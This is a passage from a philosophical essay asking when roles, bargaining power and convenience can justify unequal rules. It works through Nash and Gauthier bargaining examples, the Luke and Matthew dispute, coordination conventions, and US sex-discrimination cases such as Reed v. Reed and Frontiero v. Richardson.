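Roles can also leave outsiders worse off without wronging them so directly. A parent who spends every evening helping one child does nothing for the neighbour's child, who may need the help more. Samuel Scheffler calls this concern the distributive objection to special responsibilities. Brighouse and Swift explain in *Legitimate Parental Partiality* (2009) that the insiders benefit twice, because they enjoy the relationship and have a claim to each other's help.

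One answer is that we owe everyone a certain amount and owe our families something extra, so outsiders still get all they are due. This works well for many jobs. *Fairness and close personal relationships* (Newey, 2022) discusses a lecturer who puts her own students before other people's. This is fair given what everyone expects of lecturers, though favouring some of her own students over others would not be. The answer works less well when people compete for the same thing. Extra tuition that gets one child the last place at a good university keeps another child out.

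Brighouse and Swift ask which kinds of favouritism a loving family needs. Parents who read bedtime stories give their children an advantage at school, but reading together is also part of what makes them close. An elite private school gives children an advantage too, but parents can be just as close to a child who goes somewhere else. The value of family life therefore justifies reading the stories, even though this makes opportunities somewhat less equal, but it doesn't justify paying for the school.

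Brighouse and Swift accept that wanting the best for a child is part of loving the child, but they give this less weight than the closeness that family life depends on. They also note that the state can permit something parents do for their children and still tax the benefit, or try to stop it from leading to better jobs later. They acknowledge that their argument does not settle how much a rich parent may spend on a child while other people's children go hungry.

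### Different roles, or subordinate ones

People have often used the word "role" to present subordination as cooperation. Defenders of traditional marriage said that husbands and wives were equals with different tasks. Susan Moller Okin argued in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that this division makes women steadily more vulnerable. Girls who expect to raise children tend to train for work that fits around a family and pays less. Once a couple marries, they lose less money if the wife cuts her hours than if the husband does. Her earning power then falls further behind his, which makes it harder for her to leave and gives him more say at home.

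Okin supported this with Lenore Weitzman's study of divorce in California, which reported that women's standard of living fell by 73% in the year after divorce while men's rose by 42%. These figures were badly wrong. Richard Peterson reanalysed the data in 1996 and found a fall of 27% for women and a rise of 10% for men. Okin's argument still holds, because leaving was far more costly for the wife even on the corrected figures.

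The wife's agreement to the marriage is a weak justification for its terms. The choices she made at 18 already reflected what everyone expected of wives, and by the time she might want different terms, she can no longer easily refuse the ones she has. Her duties grow as her power shrinks, which is the reverse of the pattern in the trust.

Okin proposed that both spouses should have an equal legal claim to all the money the household earns, and that after a divorce both households should have the same standard of living. Couples would still be free to divide their work in the traditional way, with one of them staying at home with the children. If her proposal is feasible, caring for children does not require one parent to depend on the other's goodwill.

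### Testing a role

Okin's proposal separates the useful part of a role from the part that merely gives one side an advantage. The same distinction is needed in the other cases. Together, the cases suggest that a role can justify an unequal rule only if the inequality serves a worthwhile purpose of the role and goes no further than that purpose requires. People must also be able to enter the role, leave it and contest its terms without suffering unfair losses.

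Medicine shows why one-sided rules should go no further than a role requires. Diagnosis requires patients to reveal more than doctors do, but doctors once also claimed the right to withhold the diagnosis. In a survey by Donald Oken at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey at another hospital in the late 1970s, nearly all the doctors preferred to tell patients, so treating cancer evidently did not require the secrecy.

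Rules can pass this test and still be wrong if their purpose is wrong. If the purpose of caste is to keep some people ritually pure, then the brooms and black threads may have gone no further than that purpose needed. Moreau would rule such a role out because imposing its duties, taken together, does not treat the lives of those who bear them as equal in value to other lives. The duties must be considered together because many small demands can add up to a life spent in service. Moreau is unsure where the line falls, because some real duties, such as a parent's, also demand great sacrifice.

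Some roles cannot meet the requirement that people can leave on fair terms. A child cannot stop being a child, and an army would soon fail if its soldiers could go home in the middle of a battle. In these roles, the stronger party owes the most. When people cannot leave, somebody else must be able to step in for them, as a court can remove a dishonest trustee. Nobody could do this for a person born into untouchability if the courts and the village council both upheld untouchability.

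It is hard to contest a role from the inside. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, describes a financial adviser who can pass probation only by steering clients into risky investments that suit the bank. Collins argues that the adviser's role, properly understood, includes a duty to challenge that demand. But an adviser on probation can easily lose the job by objecting. The clients could object safely, but they do not know what is going on. The example resembles what happened at Australia's largest banks, which charged fees for services they never provided, sometimes to customers who had died. It took a public inquiry, which reported in 2018 and 2019, to show how widespread the dishonesty was.

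## Whether bargaining power can justify better terms

Bargaining power is the ability to obtain better terms, and it comes mostly from losing less than the other party if talks fail. An adviser on probation gives in to the bank, for example, because the bank can find another adviser more easily than the adviser can find another job. Bargaining power explains many one-sided norms, but it is less clear that it justifies any of them, since having less to lose doesn't seem to make a party deserve more.

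### Nash's rule

The mathematician John Nash developed the most widely used account of what bargaining power is worth. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two rational people who know each other's preferences, bargain equally well, and can gain by cooperating in more than one way. He measured their preferences by utility, a number that shows how much a person prefers one prospect to another, including gambles. He set four conditions, or axioms, that any solution should meet.

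An agreement must be efficient, meaning that no other available agreement is better for both people. It must be symmetrical, so that two people in interchangeable situations get the same. It must not depend on the scale used to measure either person's utility, just as a room is no warmer in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. And if the two would choose an agreement from a long list, they must choose the same one from a shorter list that still includes it. Economists call this last condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

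Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. Under that rule, the agreement is the one that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point.

To prove this, we can choose the scales so that the agreement with the largest product gives each person a gain of exactly 1. No available agreement can then give gains that add up to more than 2, because some gamble between such an agreement and the first one would have a larger product. We can then extend the list of available agreements to a symmetrical one, still with no gains that add up to more than 2. On this longer list, efficiency and symmetry require the agreement that gives each person a gain of 1. That agreement was also on the original list, so the two people must choose it there too.

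Because the scales are arbitrary, the rule does not compare one person's gain with the other's. In Nash's example, Bill swaps a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but that doesn't show that Bill did better.

The rule is much simpler when the parties are dividing money and each extra unit matters as much to them as the last. Suppose A and B have 10 to divide. If neither gets anything without an agreement, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each gets 5. If A would have 4 without an agreement and B would have nothing, the disagreement point is (4, 0) and the surplus is 6. The rule then gives A 7 and B 3. Each gains 3, so the product of their gains is 9. An equal split would give gains of 1 and 5, with a product of 5.

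A therefore gets no more of the surplus than B does, because the surplus is what the two share after A takes back the 4. But we could instead treat the 4 as a minimum that the agreement must respect, without deducting it first. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend Nash's theory to cases where part of a group could break away, and they treat what the breakaway members could get in this way. Under this approach, 5 each would be acceptable, because 5 is more than 4.

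### Savings and threats

The figures (4, 0) do not show how A and B came to be in that position. Suppose A has savings of 4, B has none, and a season's work together would turn the 4 into 10. If they fail to agree, A keeps 4 and B has nothing. The rule gives A 7 and B 3, and both are better off than before.

Now suppose that A and B each have savings of 4 and that working together would add only 2, so there is again 10 to divide. If each would keep their 4 without an agreement, the rule would give them 5 each. But A threatens to burn B's savings unless they agree. If B believes the threat, the disagreement point is (4, 0) again, and the rule again gives A 7 and B 3, which leaves B with 1 less than if they had never met.

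This is threat advantage, the bargaining power that comes from being able to make the other party worse off if talks fail. Nash's first paper does not cover it, because he assumed that neither person could affect the other's well-being without consent. He dropped that assumption in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended the theory to situations where threats matter.

Nash described his solution both as what rational people could expect and as a fair bargain. The arithmetic treats the two cases alike, which may be right as a prediction, since B has to choose between 3 and nothing in both. But it is a poor guide to what A is entitled to, because with the savings A contributes something that B lacks, while with the matches A only offers not to do something that A had no right to do.

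### Luke and Matthew

In a lecture at Cambridge, Braithwaite (1955) used Nash's work to settle a dispute between two imaginary neighbours, Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter. Each can hear the other through the wall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives each man's payoffs on his own scale, from 0 for his worst outcome to 1 for his best.

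| What happens in the evening | Luke's payoff | Matthew's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Braithwaite assumed that both men would play if they failed to agree. That is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew would find silence even worse, so Matthew can press for better terms.

How much better Matthew does depends on the bargaining rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* gives the shares under several rules. Nash's rule gives Luke only 1 evening in 14. A rule that gives both men equal gains, assuming their scales are comparable, gives him 7 in 23, and a rule favoured by David Gauthier gives him 4 in 11. Braithwaite's own answer, 17 evenings for Luke and 26 for Matthew, is the most generous to Luke but still gives Matthew more evenings.

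Matthew's position is odd because playing over Luke hurts Matthew too. When Luke is at the piano, Matthew gets 2/9 if he listens and 1/9 if he joins in. If we assume instead that the two would sit in silence if they failed to agree, Nash's rule gives Luke 13 evenings in 42, more than four times his previous share. Matthew still plays more often because Luke minds the trumpet less than Matthew minds the piano, so Luke's greater tolerance explains part of his disadvantage.

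Both men would also gain from taking equal turns. Luke would average 3/4 and Matthew about 0.61, compared with 0 and 0.11 when both play. Mutual benefit is therefore no reason to prefer Nash's timetable to an equal one.

The political philosopher Brian Barry (1979), in *Don't Shoot The Trumpeter*, objected that the usual solutions all distribute utility when they should distribute opportunity. If what matters is the opportunity to play, it seems natural to give each man the same number of evenings and let them trade if they wish. Luke would then lose no evenings because of his tolerance unless he chose to sell one.

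Choosing between these rules requires a judgement about what matters in a division, which mathematics can't provide. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each rule has some attractive properties and lacks others. Under Nash's rule, a party can end up with less when new options are added, even if they are all in its favour. Gauthier's rule avoids this, but if some of the parties later reapply it to their combined share, one of them may lose. The rule of equal gains has neither fault, but it requires us to compare one person's utility with another's.

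### Rawls's objection

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, attacked Braithwaite's solution by changing the instruments. Suppose that Matthew plays the drums, Luke plays violin sonatas, and Matthew does not care whether Luke is playing. Matthew then gets his best outcome even if they fail to agree, so by Braithwaite's method it is fair for him to drum whenever he likes. Rawls concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage" is hardly a principle of fairness.

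Rawls objected that Braithwaite took the two men's preferences and positions as given and asked only what followed from them, though he accepted game theory as an account of how egoists might behave. He wanted people to settle the principles for judging complaints first, knowing that the same principles would bind them later in circumstances they could not foresee. Matthew would be unlikely to propose that the neighbour who minds noise least should play most if he might one day live beside a drummer. Rawls's later device, the veil of ignorance, goes further and hides people's own positions from them.

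A defender of Braithwaite could reply that Matthew never threatened anyone. He minds the din less, and he needs some reason to sign an agreement. This is true, but it shows only that the agreement must leave him better off than the din does. Alternating evenings would do that for the trumpeter. The drummer is a harder case, because any limit on his drumming makes him worse off and nothing can make up for it. If he should still stop on some evenings, as most neighbours would say, the reason must be that Luke's evenings matter too.

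Rawls later widened the objection. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes him denying that threat advantage, political power, wealth or native endowments are a basis for political justice. This is much more controversial than saying that A should not profit from the matches, because a person who has gone without things to save 4 may reasonably expect the savings to count. But Rawls was discussing the principles for a society's main institutions, and he did not mean that every private bargain must ignore what people own.

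### Mutual advantage and impartiality

Barry, in *Theories of Justice*, used Luke and Matthew to introduce a contrast between justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality. If justice is mutual advantage, A can justify the 7 and 3 to B just by pointing out that 3 is more than nothing. *A Theory of Impartial Justice* (Cross, 2001) describes Barry's view of impartiality, in which people are moral equals and those who favour an inequality must be able to justify it to whoever gets least. They can't do so just by saying that others are doing very well. A might still be able to justify the larger share, for example by explaining that the savings took years of work, but could say nothing comparable about the matches.

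Barry thought that mutual advantage leaves weak parties exposed because they will accept almost anything. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128*, a newspaper column on his work, observes that people may agree to terms simply because they have no better alternative. The vulnerability objection concerned people who are left out of the agreement because they have nothing to offer, whereas people with only a little to offer are included on poor terms.

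### Gauthier's two devices

Gauthier wanted to keep mutual advantage as the basis for agreement without letting people use threats to get better terms. *Morals by Agreement* therefore proposes a rule for dividing the surplus and limits what people may bring into the bargain.

He called the rule minimax relative concession. Each party first claims the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is (4, 0), A claims 10 and B claims 6. A party's relative concession is the amount it gives up from its claim, divided by the difference between its claim and its disagreement payoff. The rule makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

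At 7 and 3, A and B each give up 3 out of a possible 6, so each concedes half. If A got 8 and B got 2, A would concede a third and B two thirds. The rule therefore chooses 7 and 3, as Nash's does. Luke does much better under this rule than under Nash's, because it takes account of the most he could have gained. He gets 4 evenings in 11, which gives him and Matthew each about 68% of the largest gain available to them.

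The rule does not apply to the 4 that A takes back first. Hardin (1988), in *Bargaining for Justice*, points out that it covers only the gains from cooperation, beyond what people could have produced by themselves. A rule of this kind can divide the surplus even-handedly and still give a bully what he wants, if he has already forced the disagreement point in his favour.

Gauthier deals with the bully through a limit he calls the Lockean proviso. It forbids "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another" (quoted in Fishkin 1988, *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification*). A worsens B's situation if B ends up worse off than B could have expected in A's absence. Lehning (1990) notes in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier distinguishes worsening someone's situation from failing to improve it, and forbids only worsening it. Gauthier also makes an exception for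 people who cannot otherwise avoid becoming worse off themselves.

If A had been absent, B would have kept the savings of 4. The proviso bars A from gaining by threatening to burn them, so the disagreement point becomes (4, 4). The surplus is 2, and each gets 5. In the other case, B would have had nothing with or without A, so the disagreement point remains (4, 0) and A still gets 7. Without the proviso, Nash's solution would give A 7 in both cases.

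The proviso is less useful for Luke and Matthew. Each could play every evening in peace if the other lived elsewhere, but no timetable can give both of them that. Each could also claim the exception, since he disturbs the other only to avoid giving up his own music. The proviso also permits harsh terms. If B is hungry and A has food, A does not worsen B's situation by refusing to share it, so A may charge a high price.

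Gauthier believed that people must accept the proviso before voluntary cooperation is possible. Even if he was right, the proviso is a moral limit on bargaining that the bargain itself does not produce. The equal split in the case of the matches is fair because we refused to count the threat. Someone who had no objection to threats would count it, and the concession rule would then give a different split.

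### Whether terms that ignore power can last

The best argument for letting bargaining power affect terms is that people will not keep to terms that ignore it. Many norms have no court to enforce them. If a norm gives A only 3 when A could have 4 by leaving, A will leave and B will get nothing. B would have been better off under a norm that took account of A's option to leave.

The philosopher Michael Moehler developed this argument in *Minimal Morality* (2018) for people who share no convention for settling their dispute, disagree too deeply to accept an arbitrator, and will fight if they cannot settle. According to *Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens 2020), he argues that they should first ensure that everyone has a minimum standard of living, as far as the disputed goods allow, and then divide the rest according to bargaining power. People who get less than the minimum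 have a reason to take what they need by force.

Suppose a person needs 3 to live on. Counting B's disagreement payoff as 3 moves the disagreement point from (4, 0) to (4, 3). The remaining 3 is divided equally, so A gets 5.5 and B gets 4.5. Even when the division is justified purely as a way to keep the peace, A therefore gets much less than under Nash's rule.

The argument from stability is partly sound, but it supports far less inequality than its defenders need. A must get at least 4 to stay. An equal split gives A 5, so A has no reason to leave. A might hold out for 7, but B might hold out for 5, and A also loses if they fail to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar game in which two people each claim a share of a bottle of wine and fight if the claims add up to more than the bottle. Any division that uses up the wine is stable, because once each person expects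 the other's claim, neither can do better by changing their own. The division they reach depends on what they expect, and a norm of equal sharing would shape those expectations.

Messina and Wiens reconstruct Moehler's argument as a formal game and find that his principle follows only if he assumes more than ordinary self-interested rationality. His argument also concerns people on the edge of violence, so it offers little support for a website's reserving the right to change its terms.

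Stability is also different from fairness. Rawls describes an old view that justice is a pact between egoists who would each dominate the others if they could. Such a pact lasts only while the parties remain roughly equal in power. When they are very unequal, the strong can maintain an arrangement for centuries without having to make it acceptable to anyone else, as caste Hindus did with untouchability.

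Barry himself used stability as an argument against mutual advantage. If people accept rules only because they gain from them, they will break the rules whenever they can gain more by doing so undetected. Gauthier replied that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy, so self-interest favours keeping agreements. Jonathan Wolff thought that cheating would matter only if it became widespread. Cross, who reports the exchange, finds the question open and also thinks it a strange basis for deciding what justice is. That seems right, since we don't usually judge whether a wage is fair by how many workers will steal from their employer, and it counts against both uses of the argument.

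Bargaining power can also change. If B saves 4 while A's savings stay the same, the disagreement point moves from (4, 0) to (4, 4), and B has reason to demand new terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Nash's rule may hold up well when new members join or new technology increases what there is to share. But it gives no protection against a change in what each party would have without an agreement. A norm based on bargaining power must change whenever that power changes, so A, who can foresee this, has a reason to stop B from saving.

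### Where the power comes from

Whether bargaining power deserves any weight depends largely on its source. It has the best claim when it comes from what a party contributes. A skilled builder who would earn 4 alone brings something to a partnership that an unskilled partner does not, and all sides of the debate allow the builder to do better in some circumstances, though they disagree about why. Gauthier holds that the builder is entitled to the 4 as a starting point. Rawls allows higher rewards if the better positions are open to all and everyone gains from the inequality, for example because higher pay draws out more effort. On his view, the builder has no claim to extra pay that benefits nobody else.

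People easily mistake scarcity for contribution. The only midwife in a valley can charge a great deal, but the price falls if another arrives, even though the first is as skilled as before. Even Gauthier did not think that people have a right to all the extra income that scarcity brings them, and he would divide that extra income by the concession rule. An impartial judge would probably go further and ask what fee is needed to keep a midwife in the valley.

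Patience has a surprisingly large effect. The economists Ingolf Ståhl and Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining as a series of alternating offers, in which any delay reduces the value of what the parties get. Suppose A and B have 10 to divide and get nothing without an agreement. Each round of delay reduces the value of a share by 10% for A and 20% for B. If A makes the first offer, A gets about 7.1 and B about 2.9, nearly the same as when A had savings of 4. A's patience does nothing for B, so it is hard to see why it should justify a larger share for A. A defender of mutual advantage can answer only that B would rather have 2.9 today than more later.

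People are often impatient because they are poor. A worker whose rent is due on Friday can't spend a month haggling over wages. Need can weaken a party's position even when delay isn't a factor. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units of money and neither gets anything if talks fail, but B is poor and the first few units matter most to B. If B's utility is the square root of the money, and A values every unit equally, Nash's rule gives A 6.7 and B 3.3. B gets less because B needs the money more and so has more to fear from ending up with nothing. From an impartial standpoint, B's need would usually count in B's favour.

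Few people defend threats of harm. Gauthier's proviso and Rawls's objection both exclude them, though Braithwaite's solution counts them. Defining a threat of harm is harder. Nash mentions talks between an employer and a union as an example of bargaining, and a union's power lies mostly in its ability to strike. A strike usually leaves the employer no worse off than if the workers had never existed, so the proviso allows it. But fruit pickers who walk out halfway through the harvest may well leave the farmer worse off than if they had never come, because the farmer would have hired somebody else. Many people would still side with the pickers if the farmer paid starvation wages, but the proviso does not take account of how bad the existing terms are.

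Both sides would most like to exclude bargaining power that comes from past injustice, but this source is also the hardest to detect in an agreement. If A stole the 4 from B last year, the proviso forbids A to profit from it, but applying the proviso requires knowing about the theft. After a few generations, it may be impossible to trace. Otsuka quotes Rawls's solution of measuring everyone's gains from an equal division, so that accidents of history do not affect the principles for a society's institutions. Nobody then has to trace each holding, but the method also disregards advantages that people acquired honestly.

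The source of A's savings matters because the advantage they give can last indefinitely. Suppose again that A starts with 4 and B with nothing, that each season's work adds 6, and that each of them spends 3 a season on food and rent. Nash's rule gives A 7 and B 3, so after spending, A has 4 left and B has nothing, and the next season begins as the last one did. If they had divided the 10 equally once, each would have saved 2, and Nash's rule would have given them 5 each in every later season.

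## When convenience justifies an unequal rule

Convenience is the only argument for the two neighbours' rule that the driver from the lane always waits. It may be a good reason to have a rule, but it doesn't explain why the same driver should do all the waiting.

### Problems that need different actions

The neighbours face what the philosopher Cailin O'Connor calls a complementary coordination problem, in which two people do well only if they act differently. The examples in her lecture *Evolving a Gendered Division of Labor* include the tango, where one partner has to lead and the other follow, and a household that fails if two people plough and nobody cooks. The couple choosing between golf and the opera, by contrast, had to do the same thing.

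Suppose that going first at the junction is worth 6, waiting while the other driver goes is worth 4, and both drivers get 0 if both go or both wait. Without a rule, each has to guess what the other will do. If both use the same strategy, the only equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing alone, is for each to go 60% of the time. Going is worth 6 on the 40% of mornings when the other driver waits, and waiting is worth 4 on the 60% when the other goes, so each driver expects 2.4 either way. On 52% of mornings, they both go or both wait.

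If the driver from the lane always waits, that driver gets 4 and the driver on the road gets 6. Both do much better than 2.4. If they took turns, each would average 5 minus *c*, where *c* is what each loses by having to keep track of whose turn it is. The driver from the lane therefore does better under the fixed rule only if *c* is more than 1.

If *c* is 0.5, turn-taking gives each driver 4.5, or 9 in total, while the fixed rule gives 10 in total. The fixed rule is therefore more efficient, but compared with turn-taking, the driver on the road gains 1.5 and the driver from the lane loses 0.5. For any *c* between 0 and 1, the fixed rule produces a larger total but leaves the disfavoured driver worse off than turn-taking would.

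At a junction *c* is tiny, because the neighbours only have to remember who went first yesterday. It can be much larger at work. O'Connor observes in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) that people often get more done when each of them specialises in a different skill. If a surgeon and an anaesthetist swapped jobs every other day, they would treat each other fairly, but their patients would get worse care.

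### Which side the rule favours

The neighbours could instead adopt the opposite rule, under which the driver on the road always waits. It would save as much trouble and would give 6 to the driver from the lane. Convenience therefore justifies having one of the two rules, but it cannot justify choosing either over the other. Similarly, if a company saves money by giving all its customers the same terms, the saving is no reason for those terms to favour the company.

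Sometimes it hardly matters which rule is chosen. In *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* (2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell gives the standard example of driving on the left or the right, where people care only that everyone does the same. An arbitrary choice is harmless there because nobody loses by it, but when one role is better than the other, an arbitrary choice also decides who gets the worse role.

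There may be a separate reason to favour one side. If cars on the road are going faster and take longer to stop, it is safer for the driver from the lane to wait. O'Connor notes that nearly all societies agree on which sex hunts big game and which looks after small infants, while it is almost random which sex makes rope or carries burdens. An appeal to natural differences is therefore more plausible for hunting than for rope-making.

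A good reason for giving someone a task is not a reason for giving that person the better reward. O'Connor cites Alesina and colleagues (2013), who found that men tend to have more economic advantage and power in societies that traditionally farmed with ploughs than in those that used hoes. Ploughing takes strength, which may explain why men did it, but that doesn't show that they should control the grain.

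Changing an existing rule can cause confusion, which its defenders can cite as a reason to keep it. This harm is real but happens once, while the rule disadvantages the same side every day. If switching to turn-taking caused the driver from the lane a loss of 50 through delays and near misses, and then brought a gain of 0.5 each morning, the gains would offset the loss after 100 mornings.

A convenient rule can also come to feel morally right whichever side it favours. Sugden (2005), in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, argues that a rule is likely to acquire moral force if nearly everyone follows it and each follower wants the people they deal with to follow it too. Both rules at the junction meet these conditions, because a driver who waits wants the other to go, and a driver who goes wants the other to wait. Neither condition requires the rule to be fair. The driver on the road may be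 sincerely indignant when the driver from the lane pulls out first, but would have come to accept waiting under the opposite rule.

### Lotteries, turns and payments

The neighbours could toss a coin once to decide who will always wait. This takes almost no effort, and before the toss each of them can expect 5. The toss gives the loser a reason for having to wait, but a much weaker reason for having to wait every day for twenty years. A single toss is best suited to things that happen once or that people can't divide. The neighbours could toss a coin every morning instead, but that would probably be more trouble than taking turns.

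Taking turns is the obvious solution for people who meet often and can do both jobs. Strangers can also take turns if the rule depends on something they can both see. On a narrow path, for example, the taller person could step aside on even dates and the shorter person on odd ones. But people step aside largely by habit, and a habit that changes from day to day is hard to keep up.

Compensation avoids the cost of switching. If the payoffs are money, the driver on the road can go first every day and pay the other driver 1 each time, which leaves both with 5. Both do better than under turn-taking whenever *c* is above 0, as long as the payment costs nothing to make. A driver who rejects turn-taking as too much trouble and also refuses to pay is defending the extra 1 and can't appeal to convenience.

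Payment is sometimes impractical because collecting a small sum can cost more than the sum is worth, or because some people would find it insulting to be paid for giving way. If payment is impractical and the burden of turn-taking exceeds 1, the fixed rule is justified, and the driver from the lane can fairly object only to how the neighbours chose who waits.

### Why the possessor keeps the resource

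The biologist John Maynard Smith used a game called hawk-dove to study how animals compete for food or territory. A hawk is ready to fight for the prize, and a dove retreats from anyone who will fight. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2021) reports an experiment with a version in which a hawk that meets a dove gets 50 and the dove gets 0. Two doves get 15 each, and two hawks lose 25 each. If nothing distinguishes the players, each plays hawk with probability 7/12 in equilibrium and gets 6.25 on average.

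They can do much better if whoever already has the prize plays hawk and the other plays dove. Nobody then fights, and a player who is the possessor half the time averages 25. The opposite convention, in which possessors give way to newcomers, would prevent fights equally well in the simple game. But Kokko and colleagues (2006), cited by Fabbri and colleagues, surveyed research on animals and found 84 species in which the possessor keeps the resource and only one in which the newcomer takes it.

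Biologists have suggested several reasons for this. A possessor may be in a better position to fight, or may value a territory more after learning where the food is. Under the opposite convention, an animal might lose each territory before getting much use out of it. These reasons go beyond the convenience of not fighting, because they favour the possessor in particular.

Sugden (1989) applied the idea to people in *Spontaneous Order*, which describes an unwritten rule about driftwood in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. Whoever was first onto a stretch of shore after high tide could gather the wood there into piles and mark each pile with two stones. Nobody else would touch the piles, but the owner lost the right to any that were still there after two more high tides.

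In the experiment by Fabbri and colleagues, 474 people played 30 rounds with changing partners. When one player in each pair held the 50 tokens at stake, possessors played hawk more often than challengers, especially if they had won the tokens in a work task or a treasure hunt. In another version, the computer randomly labelled one player red and the other blue each round. A rule such as "red wins" would have worked as a fair lottery and given everyone an average of 25 tokens, but almost none of the groups settled on one.

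The players couldn't talk, so nobody could propose a meaning for the colours. Neighbours who agree to toss a coin don't have that problem. Still, the result suggests that an arbitrary rule is less convenient than it seems, because people must first accept that it settles the matter.

The convention that the possessor keeps the resource also works best when everyone is sometimes the possessor. The biologist Alan Grafen (1987) pointed out that individuals who always lose under it eventually have no reason to respect it, which he called the desperado effect. In the Yorkshire village, anyone could get up early, and nobody could reserve wood for long, but families can hold land for centuries. Avoiding fights is a reason to let people keep what they have for now, but it does little to justify a distribution in which some people never have anything.

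### The cost of sorting people into categories

Conventions often assign roles by categories such as sex, age or race. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, O'Connor (2022) explains that these categories help people coordinate efficiently but also allow one whole group to get the worse role every time.

Sorting people into roles has drawbacks, as ballroom dancing shows. If men always lead and women always follow, new partners don't have to discuss who leads. But the rule doesn't settle who leads when two women want to dance together, and a man who would rather follow never gets the chance. Dancers who care little about which part they take could settle the question in a few seconds without the rule, and for those who care a lot, it does more harm than good. Dancers could also let the taller partner lead, or wear a badge to show which part they prefer. The convention suits dance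 halls mainly because most of the men there already want to dance with women.

Aja Watkins and Rory Smead (2020) raise a similar difficulty in their review of *The Origins of Unfairness*. If people in two categories of equal size meet at random, half of all meetings are between members of the same category, and the rule doesn't help them. With three equal categories, only a third of meetings are between members of the same category. If everyone has a different height, a rule based on height works every time.

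At the junction, a rule with two categories gives members of the disfavoured one a payoff of 4 in half of their meetings and 2.4 in the rest, an average of 3.2. If the shorter person always gives way, even the shortest person gets 4. A rule based on height would still favour men in most meetings with women, so it is not especially fair, but the comparison shows that a rule based on sex may not be the most convenient one. Two categories do as well as height only when each meeting involves one person from each category, as in a marriage between a man and a woman.

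### When the same people always give way

Farrell also mentions a rule of the American South before the civil rights era. White people expected Black people to make way for them on the pavement, and enforced this harshly. Convenience did not justify the rule. It did prevent collisions, and stepping aside takes only a second, but keeping to the right would have worked just as well without treating anyone as inferior.

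Milder rules can be harder to criticise individually. In an office, the same woman may take the minutes, book the room and organise the leaving presents because she did it last time and it's easier not to discuss it. Each job is small, so a complaint about any one of them sounds petty.

Suppose a community has 100 such rules, each giving 6 to one side and 4 to the other. If a separate coin toss settles who benefits from each rule, a person can expect 500 in total and will very probably get between 480 and 520. If the same category loses every time, its members get 400 and everyone else gets 600. Each rule leaves them with only 1 less than an equal split would, which may be less than the trouble of taking turns, but the 100 rules together leave them with 100 less.

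Small conveniences therefore have to be justified together when they all burden the same people. If the community reversed half of the rules, each side would get 500 without having to take turns under every rule, and each rule would be as simple to follow as before. Anyone who resists even that must have a reason other than convenience for keeping the rules as they are.

### Administrative convenience in law

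Governments use simple rules because judging every case separately takes time and money. In the early 1970s the US Supreme Court decided two cases about rules that avoided case-by-case judgments by treating men and women differently.

*Reed v. Reed* (1971) began after a boy, Richard Reed, died in Idaho without a will. His separated parents, Sally and Cecil, each applied to administer his estate. Idaho law ranked relatives in 11 classes and put mothers and fathers in the same one. When a man and a woman of the same class both applied, the court had to choose the man. This saved a hearing on which was better qualified.

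The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that reducing the courts' work was a legitimate aim, but it unanimously struck the rule down. It held that preferring either sex merely to avoid hearings was "the very kind of arbitrary legislative choice" that the Constitution forbids. A rule that always preferred women would have failed for the same reason. The rule also did not save very many hearings, since it could not decide between two brothers. A coin toss would have saved all of them, though it would have ignored the applicants' abilities as completely as the rule did. Idaho had already adopted a new code, due to take effect in 1972, that dropped the preference.

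In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a rule on military benefits. A serviceman received a larger housing allowance and medical care for his wife whether or not she depended on him, but a servicewoman received them for her husband only if she proved that she provided more than half of his support. Sharron Frontiero, an Air Force lieutenant, could not prove this because her husband, a student, had living expenses of about $354 a month and received $205 of that in veterans' benefits.

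The government argued that wives usually depended on their husbands and husbands rarely depended on their wives, so it was cheaper to check only the husbands. Justice William Brennan answered that the government had no concrete evidence of any saving. To show one, it would have to prove that paying every serviceman cost less than finding out which wives were dependent. Many wives would have failed the test. On Brennan's figures, the wife in a typical military family would have had to use about 75% of the family's income to count as dependent. The check was also cheap, because the military relied on sworn statements and held no hearings.

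The government could also have treated every husband as dependent. About 99% of the armed forces were men, so this would have added very little to the cost. The existing rule presumed that servicemen's wives were dependent and saved money by not presuming the same about the husbands of the few servicewomen.

Brennan also held that convenience would not have justified the law even if the saving had been real. He wrote that the law relied on the effects of long-standing discrimination against women at work to justify "heaping on additional economic disadvantages". Wives were often dependent partly because employers had treated women badly, and the government then used their dependence as a reason to pay a servicewoman's family less.

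Eight of the nine justices agreed that the rule was unconstitutional, but only four wanted to treat distinctions by sex as strictly as distinctions by race. Three others thought that *Reed* was enough to decide the case and that the Court should not go further while the states were still debating an Equal Rights Amendment.

### Why age limits seem different

Few people object to a fixed voting age, although some 16-year-olds understand politics better than many 40-year-olds. Like Idaho's rule, it treats people by category to avoid testing them individually. But a 16-year-old who can't vote will be able to in a few years, so nearly everyone spends time on both sides of the rule, rather like taking turns. Testing each voter's judgement would also be expensive and, worse, officials could use the test to exclude their opponents.

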